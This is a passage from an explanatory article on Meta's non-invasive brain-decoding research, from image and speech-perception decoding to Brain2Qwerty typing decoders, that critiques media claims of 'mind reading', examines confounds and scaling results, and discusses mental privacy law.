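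Some coverage of the image study made a more serious mistake by claiming that the system could picture people's thoughts, when nobody in the study had to imagine anything. VentureBeat wrote that it produced "highly accurate images" of what a person was "looking at or thinking of", and a podcast from the French science outlet Futura made a similar claim. VentureBeat also presented the 70% as the accuracy of "retrieving or recreating an image", when it was how often the right picture appeared among five guesses from a list of 200.

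The same article quotes the paper's warning that accuracy "considerably diminishes" when people imagine things, so its writer could have avoided the mistake. Benchetrit and colleagues based that warning on earlier studies, one of which also found that people could disrupt decoding by counting backward. The team concluded that consent is a technical requirement for decoding as well as a legal one. VentureBeat sensibly pointed out that counting backward only protects people who know it works.

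Meta claimed to decode images that people saw, not ones they imagined. Meta AI's 2023 announcement, *Toward a real-time decoding of images from brain activity*, which King co-signed, refers to images "perceived and processed by the brain" and admits that the results are imperfect and that fMRI gives better ones. A social media post from the company, reproduced by Coinspeaker, also specified "image perception". But the announcement left out the paper's warning about imagination, the caveat most likely to keep readers from thinking that Meta had decoded imagined images.

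It also made the system sound closer to practical use than it was. It called the work "an important milestone" and said that the system "can be deployed in real time", but the study used existing recordings and got its best reconstructions by averaging repeated viewings. It also raised the prospect of helping people who have lost the ability to speak, which is a long way from recognising what someone is looking at. The Decoder's *Meta's new AI system can generate images from brain data in milliseconds* took the claim about speed further. MEG takes readings every millisecond, but the full reconstructions used a second and a half of signal.

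The 2022 announcement had similar problems. It stated that the volunteers were listening, that the system needed a pool of audio clips and that this was "only a first step". But it opened with the 69 million people who suffer traumatic brain injuries each year, and it described the 73% top-ten accuracy as "from a vocabulary of 793 words". The system was choosing among 1,594 clips that together contained that vocabulary. A reader could easily conclude that it was recognising individual words from most of everyday English.

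Meta's announcements therefore contributed to exaggerated ideas of how practical the technology was, but the claim that it could produce pictures of people's thoughts came mainly from the news outlets.

King and Meta do not appear to have publicly corrected that claim. A Meta spokesperson had emailed VentureBeat material for its article, so the company could easily have objected, but the article still says "thinking of" and carries no correction. King's website has no correction either. Its press list includes the TIME interview and two French magazine articles, in *Pour la Science* and *La Recherche*, whose titles are about AI that mimics brain activity and about the brain's language networks, not mind reading.

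The closest thing to a correction was a change in the speech paper's title, from decoding "speech" in 2022 to decoding "speech perception" by the time the journal published the paper on 5 October 2023. VentureBeat's article about images of what people were "thinking of" appeared less than two weeks later.

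## Typed sentences, products and mental privacy, 2025 to 2026

In 2022 King had said that patients would need a device that decodes what they want to say, not what they hear. His team's first attempt used typing instead of speech because a typist can keep still from the neck up. Meta's *Using AI to decode language from the brain* (2025), which announced the results on 7 February, explained that moving the mouth and tongue "heavily corrupts" brain recordings.

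### How Brain2Qwerty works

The system, Brain2Qwerty, was trained on brain recordings from 35 skilled typists at a research centre in San Sebastián, Spain. Lévy, Zhang and colleagues (2025, *Brain-to-Text Decoding*) recorded 20 of them with EEG and 20 with MEG, including five who did both. Each volunteer read a Spanish sentence on a screen, one word at a time, and typed it from memory after a 1.5-second pause. The screen did not show the typed letters, so that the volunteers' eyes would not follow the text as they typed.

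The decoder has three stages. A convolutional network, which looks for patterns in short stretches of signal, takes the half-second around each key press and guesses the key. A transformer revises the guesses using the rest of the sentence. Finally, the small language model built from Spanish Wikipedia helps to choose the output. Each candidate character c gets a score:

score(c) = log p(c) + 5 × LM(c)

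Here p(c) is the probability from the first two stages, and LM(c) is the language model's score for c given the characters already chosen. The team found the weight of 5 by trying different values. The system keeps the 30 best partial sentences, so it can keep an unlikely letter if later letters make it more plausible.

For the sentence "las teorias reducen los numeros" (theories reduce the numbers), the convolutional network produced "las tangpas re udnndl slindiis". The transformer turned this into "las geoolas redicen los numeios", and the language model got the whole sentence right. The system also corrected typing errors. When one volunteer typed "ek benefucui syoera kis ruesgis", it returned the sentence shown on the screen, "el beneficio supera los riesgos" (the benefit outweighs the risks). A patient would welcome such corrections, but they also mean that some of the accuracy comes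 from the language model's training on Spanish.

In this first version of the paper, the average character error rate was 32% with MEG and 67% with EEG. In the published version, the rates were 29% and 65%. Individual error rates with MEG ranged from 19% to 45%, so the "up to 80%" of characters decoded correctly in Meta's announcement refers to the best volunteers.

The test was also narrow. Everyone typed from the same 128 sentences, and the team held back a tenth of them, about 13, for the final test. In words that had not appeared in training, the decoder got 68% of the characters wrong before the language model's corrections. But the decoder had very little training data. The Express Tribune's *Meta's Brain Typing Breakthrough* reported that participants spent around 20 hours in the scanner, but that was roughly the total for all of them, and each person contributed less than an hour.

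### Brain signals and moving hands

King had warned TIME in 2022 that a decoder could score well by reading muscle activity. Typing keeps the face still but moves the hands, so the sensors might pick up signals directly from the hands or the keyboard.

Lévy and colleagues took reasonable precautions against this. They replaced the keyboard's metal springs with non-magnetic ones, placed the keyboard 70 centimetres from the sensors and filtered out signals above 20 hertz, where most muscle activity lies. The difference in signal between left-hand and right-hand key presses also showed the pattern across the sensors that motor cortex activity usually produces. Recording hand muscle activity at the same time would have been a stronger check.

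Brain2Qwerty could also have used timing as a shortcut. The decoder receives the time of each key press, and a fast typist presses several keys within half a second, so neighbouring stretches of signal overlap. In *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text*, Jayalath and Parker Jones (2026) tested an earlier decoder from King's team, which identified words that people heard or read, by replacing the brain recordings with synthetic signals that contained no brain activity. Accuracy fell only from 22.3% to 22.0%. The overlap had revealed how long each word lasted, and the decoder had learned to guess words from their duration. Timing cannot explain all of Brain2Qwerty's accuracy, because the EEG recordings provided the same timing information and the decoder did far worse with them. With MEG, it must be getting more from the signal itself.

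That signal mostly reflects finger movements. When Brain2Qwerty was wrong, it tended to predict a key close to the correct one, and its internal representations separated left-hand from right-hand keys although nobody had labelled the hands. Lévy and colleagues conclude that it "primarily relies on motor representations". They also suggest that higher-level thinking plays a part, because the decoder did worse when people made typing errors. This is weak evidence, since hesitant or misplaced finger movements would be harder to decode anyway.

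A decoder that reads the motor cortex could still help paralysed people, as implants do. But Brain2Qwerty uses the signal until 0.3 seconds after each key press, and left and right hands were easiest to tell apart 40 milliseconds after the press. Some of the useful signal may therefore come from the brain's response to feeling the finger move, and a paralysed person would lack that response.

Live Science's headline, *New AI model converts your thought into full written speech*, overstates the result. According to the article, volunteers typed sentences that someone else had written, and the model reproduced those sentences.

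### No path for products

King told MIT Technology Review that February that the work was "not at all towards products", and that his message was always the same: "I don't think there is a path for products because it's too difficult." Futurism quotes him telling the magazine that understanding the principles of the human brain could inform the development of machine intelligence, and that "That's the path."

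The company was far more optimistic in April 2017, when it was still called Facebook. It announced that it wanted people to type by thought at 100 words a minute, using sensors worn on the head and no surgery. Two years later Mark Chevillet, who oversaw the research, told Fortune (2019) that a product was still at least ten years away. In 2021 Facebook gave up on the head-worn device and turned to wristbands that read nerve signals on their way to the hand. It said the wristbands had "a nearer-term path to market", according to The Information. Meta began selling such a wristband with its smart glasses in September 2025. The wristband relies on the kind of muscle activity that King's team tries to keep out of its recordings.

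King's remark fits this history, and obstacles such as the shielded room and the need to keep still were real. But he was more pessimistic than the paper he had co-written, in which Lévy and colleagues say that newer, wearable MEG sensors may solve the portability problem. "No path" is best read as a statement about consumer products, since the paper and Meta's announcement both present the research as a step towards devices for patients.

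### Passwords, privacy and the law

Six months later, the hosts of StarTalk pressed King on mental privacy. The show's transcript does not label the speakers, but the answers about brain recordings and French law are recognisably his.

King said that researchers could decode perception and motor control in certain cases, but could not decode a person's train of thought or "extract your password from brain activity". He did not expect anyone to read dreams soon either. In 2022, according to Smithsonian Magazine, he told New Scientist that researchers had no clue whether decoding thought was possible. By 2025 he doubted it because the signal was noisy, and he stressed that scanners work only in the laboratory. He concluded that the risks "seem limited" for now.

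Part of his argument was that averaging out the noise requires repetition, and a passing thought isn't repeated. Jayalath and Parker Jones have since measured the benefit of repetition. After removing the timing shortcut, they decoded sentences from brain recordings of a person listening to speech, using a 92-word vocabulary and a language model. The word error rate was 65.6% with one recording of each word and 36.6% with five.

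King was asked when society should set rules, and he said it already had. He cited a French ban on using brain data for marketing and the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, which limits what researchers may do with brain imaging data. The French Civil Code allows brain imaging only for medicine, scientific research and expert evidence in court. Since 2021, it has excluded functional imaging, which records brain activity, from that evidence.

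These rules offer real protection against a company that wants to scan its customers, but less against the danger one of the hosts raised next, that a future state might use a scanner to extract information during an interrogation. The GDPR does not cover criminal investigations, which fall under a separate EU directive, or national security.

King replied that a state would not need an MRI machine to force people to give away their "passport", as the transcript has it, though he may have said "password". The serious argument in his joke is that governments already have cruder and cheaper ways to make people talk. But a working brain decoder would still be valuable to an interrogator, because people under duress can lie and the decoder could check their answers. A better reason for calm is that current decoders need the subject's cooperation. The subject must stay still, usually for hours,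 and can ruin the recording by moving or thinking about something else. King added that if the risk exists, scientists should work out what could lead to it.

### Version 2

Meta announced Brain2Qwerty v2 on 29 June 2026. Nine healthy volunteers typed about 22,000 English sentences, and the team recorded each person with MEG for ten hours. That is about ten times as much data per person as in the first study and four times as much in total.

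The new decoder does not need the timing of each keystroke. An encoder reads characters from a continuous stretch of signal, a second network groups them into words, and Qwen3, an open language model fine-tuned for the task, turns the result into a sentence. The team also had three AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 try to improve the code. The Decoder reports that the agents found useful adjustments to the training, but that on an open-ended task their changes crashed most of the jobs they ran.

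Average word accuracy was 61%, and the best participant reached 78%. Meta's *From Brain Waves to Words* (2026) says that "more than half" of that participant's sentences had at most one wrong word, but The Decoder's account of the paper puts the share at 47%.

Meta also compared the 61% with "8% word accuracy from other non-invasive methods". That figure seems to come from an fMRI study with a word error rate of 92 to 94%, and fMRI is too slow to follow individual keystrokes. The first Brain2Qwerty is a fairer comparison, and its method of correcting text reached 57% when the team applied it to the new recordings.

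The large language model improved the words but made the characters worse:

| Method, on the new recordings | Wrong words | Wrong characters |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder alone | 55% | 28% |
| Encoder with version 1's language model | 43% | 26% |
| Full version 2 | 39% | 31% |

This happens because Qwen3 tends to produce a fluent sentence rather than a garbled one, even when the brain signal does not support it. For the participant with the worst results, the system turned "cars are not allowed on this road" into "had she not fallen down the stairs". A patient's doctor or family could take a fluent mistake for what the patient meant, whereas they could see that a garbled sentence was wrong.

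Reports disagree about whether version 2 works in real time. Meta called it "capable of real-time sentence decoding", and Road to VR's *Meta's Brain AI Takes a Step Closer to Telepathy* listed real-time decoding among the improvements. The Next Web wrote that the system could not work in real time and needed a full typing session to finish first. The Decoder, drawing on the paper, also wrote that real-time use was still missing, although the team had removed one barrier by decoding without keystroke times.

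The Decoder's account is the most convincing. *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings* (Zhang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) refers in its abstract to "real-time" recordings, which is not the same as producing text while somebody types. The Next Web was right to reject Meta's claim, but it seems to have confused the system's two versions, since it also wrote that the current design needs the exact time of each key press. "A full typing session" is probably too strong, because both versions work on whole sentences and should only have to wait for the end of a sentence.

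### Testing the physics argument

Version 2 is a useful test of King's claim on StarTalk that the main constraint is the physics of the signal, not the AI. The team still used MEG, so any large improvement had to come from something other than a change in recording method.

Most of the improvement seems to have come from more data. According to *Text Without Typing*, published by DeepLearning.AI, the encoder got roughly 50% of characters wrong with 20 hours of training data and roughly 25% with 90 hours. The first study had a similar amount of data, 21.5 hours, and its convolutional network alone got 52% of correctly typed characters wrong. The tasks differed in language and difficulty, so the similarity between the 50% and 52% error rates may be partly luck, but it suggests that the extra recordings mattered more than the new design. On the full dataset, replacing the old language model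 with Qwen3 lowered the word error rate by only four percentage points.

Training the system on everyone's data also helped, lowering the median participant's word error rate to 47.8%, from 66.5% when it was trained on that person's data alone. King had told StarTalk that detailed knowledge was difficult to transfer from one brain to another, but some of it does transfer, at least for typing.

Zhang and colleagues report that accuracy improves log-linearly with data, so each doubling brings about the same gain. On the figures above, a doubling cuts character errors by about 12 percentage points. Training can't recover information that never reached the sensors, so the curve will flatten before errors reach zero, which at this rate would happen at around 400 hours. Nobody has yet found where it flattens. Meta suggests that data alone could further narrow the gap with surgical implants, which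 is plausible, though the gap is wide. The Decoder puts the word error rate of implants for typing at below 2%.

So King's argument was too pessimistic when applied to typing. Scanner noise had not set the limit in the first study, because more data from the same kind of machine roughly halved the errors. Physics still matters a great deal, since the same decoder in the first study made twice as many errors with EEG as with MEG.

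His argument holds up better for private thoughts, but the part about averaging needs correcting. Version 2 can decode a sentence typed only once. It needs repetition during training, when it learns what thousands of examples of each common letter share. Typing supplies those examples because the keyboard records which letter was pressed. Nobody has such a record for a daydream, so researchers cannot simply collect more labelled data, and this may prove as serious an obstacle as the noise.

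Patients who cannot move face a similar problem, because they cannot type the examples a decoder would learn from. Lévy and colleagues had acknowledged that their method was "not applicable to locked-in individuals". They proposed either asking patients to imagine typing, or building a decoder that works on people whose data it was not trained on. The team tested neither approach on patients in version 2. Better sensors would not solve the lack of training examples, though they could make the equipment more practical. The team got nearly full performance with half the sensors, and smaller sensors now work at room temperature, but Road to VR notes that these still need magnetic shielding.

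### Telepathy, three times out of four

The 2026 headlines were no more restrained than those of 2023. Road to VR wrote of "telepathy" and "thought-to-text", although it explained in the article that the volunteers were typing. A French headline described an AI that could "lire dans les pensées 3 fois sur 4" (read minds three times out of four).

The most likely source of "three times out of four" is the 78% word accuracy of version 2's best participant, although the average was 61%. The phrase may instead come from the first version's published average of 71% of characters. These figures measure how accurately the system decoded words or characters that people typed with their fingers, so they can't show how often a machine reads a thought.

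King's name appears on the paper, but coverage of version 2 relied mainly on Meta's announcement. The Decoder quoted him from an interview on a broader subject, in which he said that concepts such as reasoning and thinking "may need to be re-evaluated" in light of what AI can now do.
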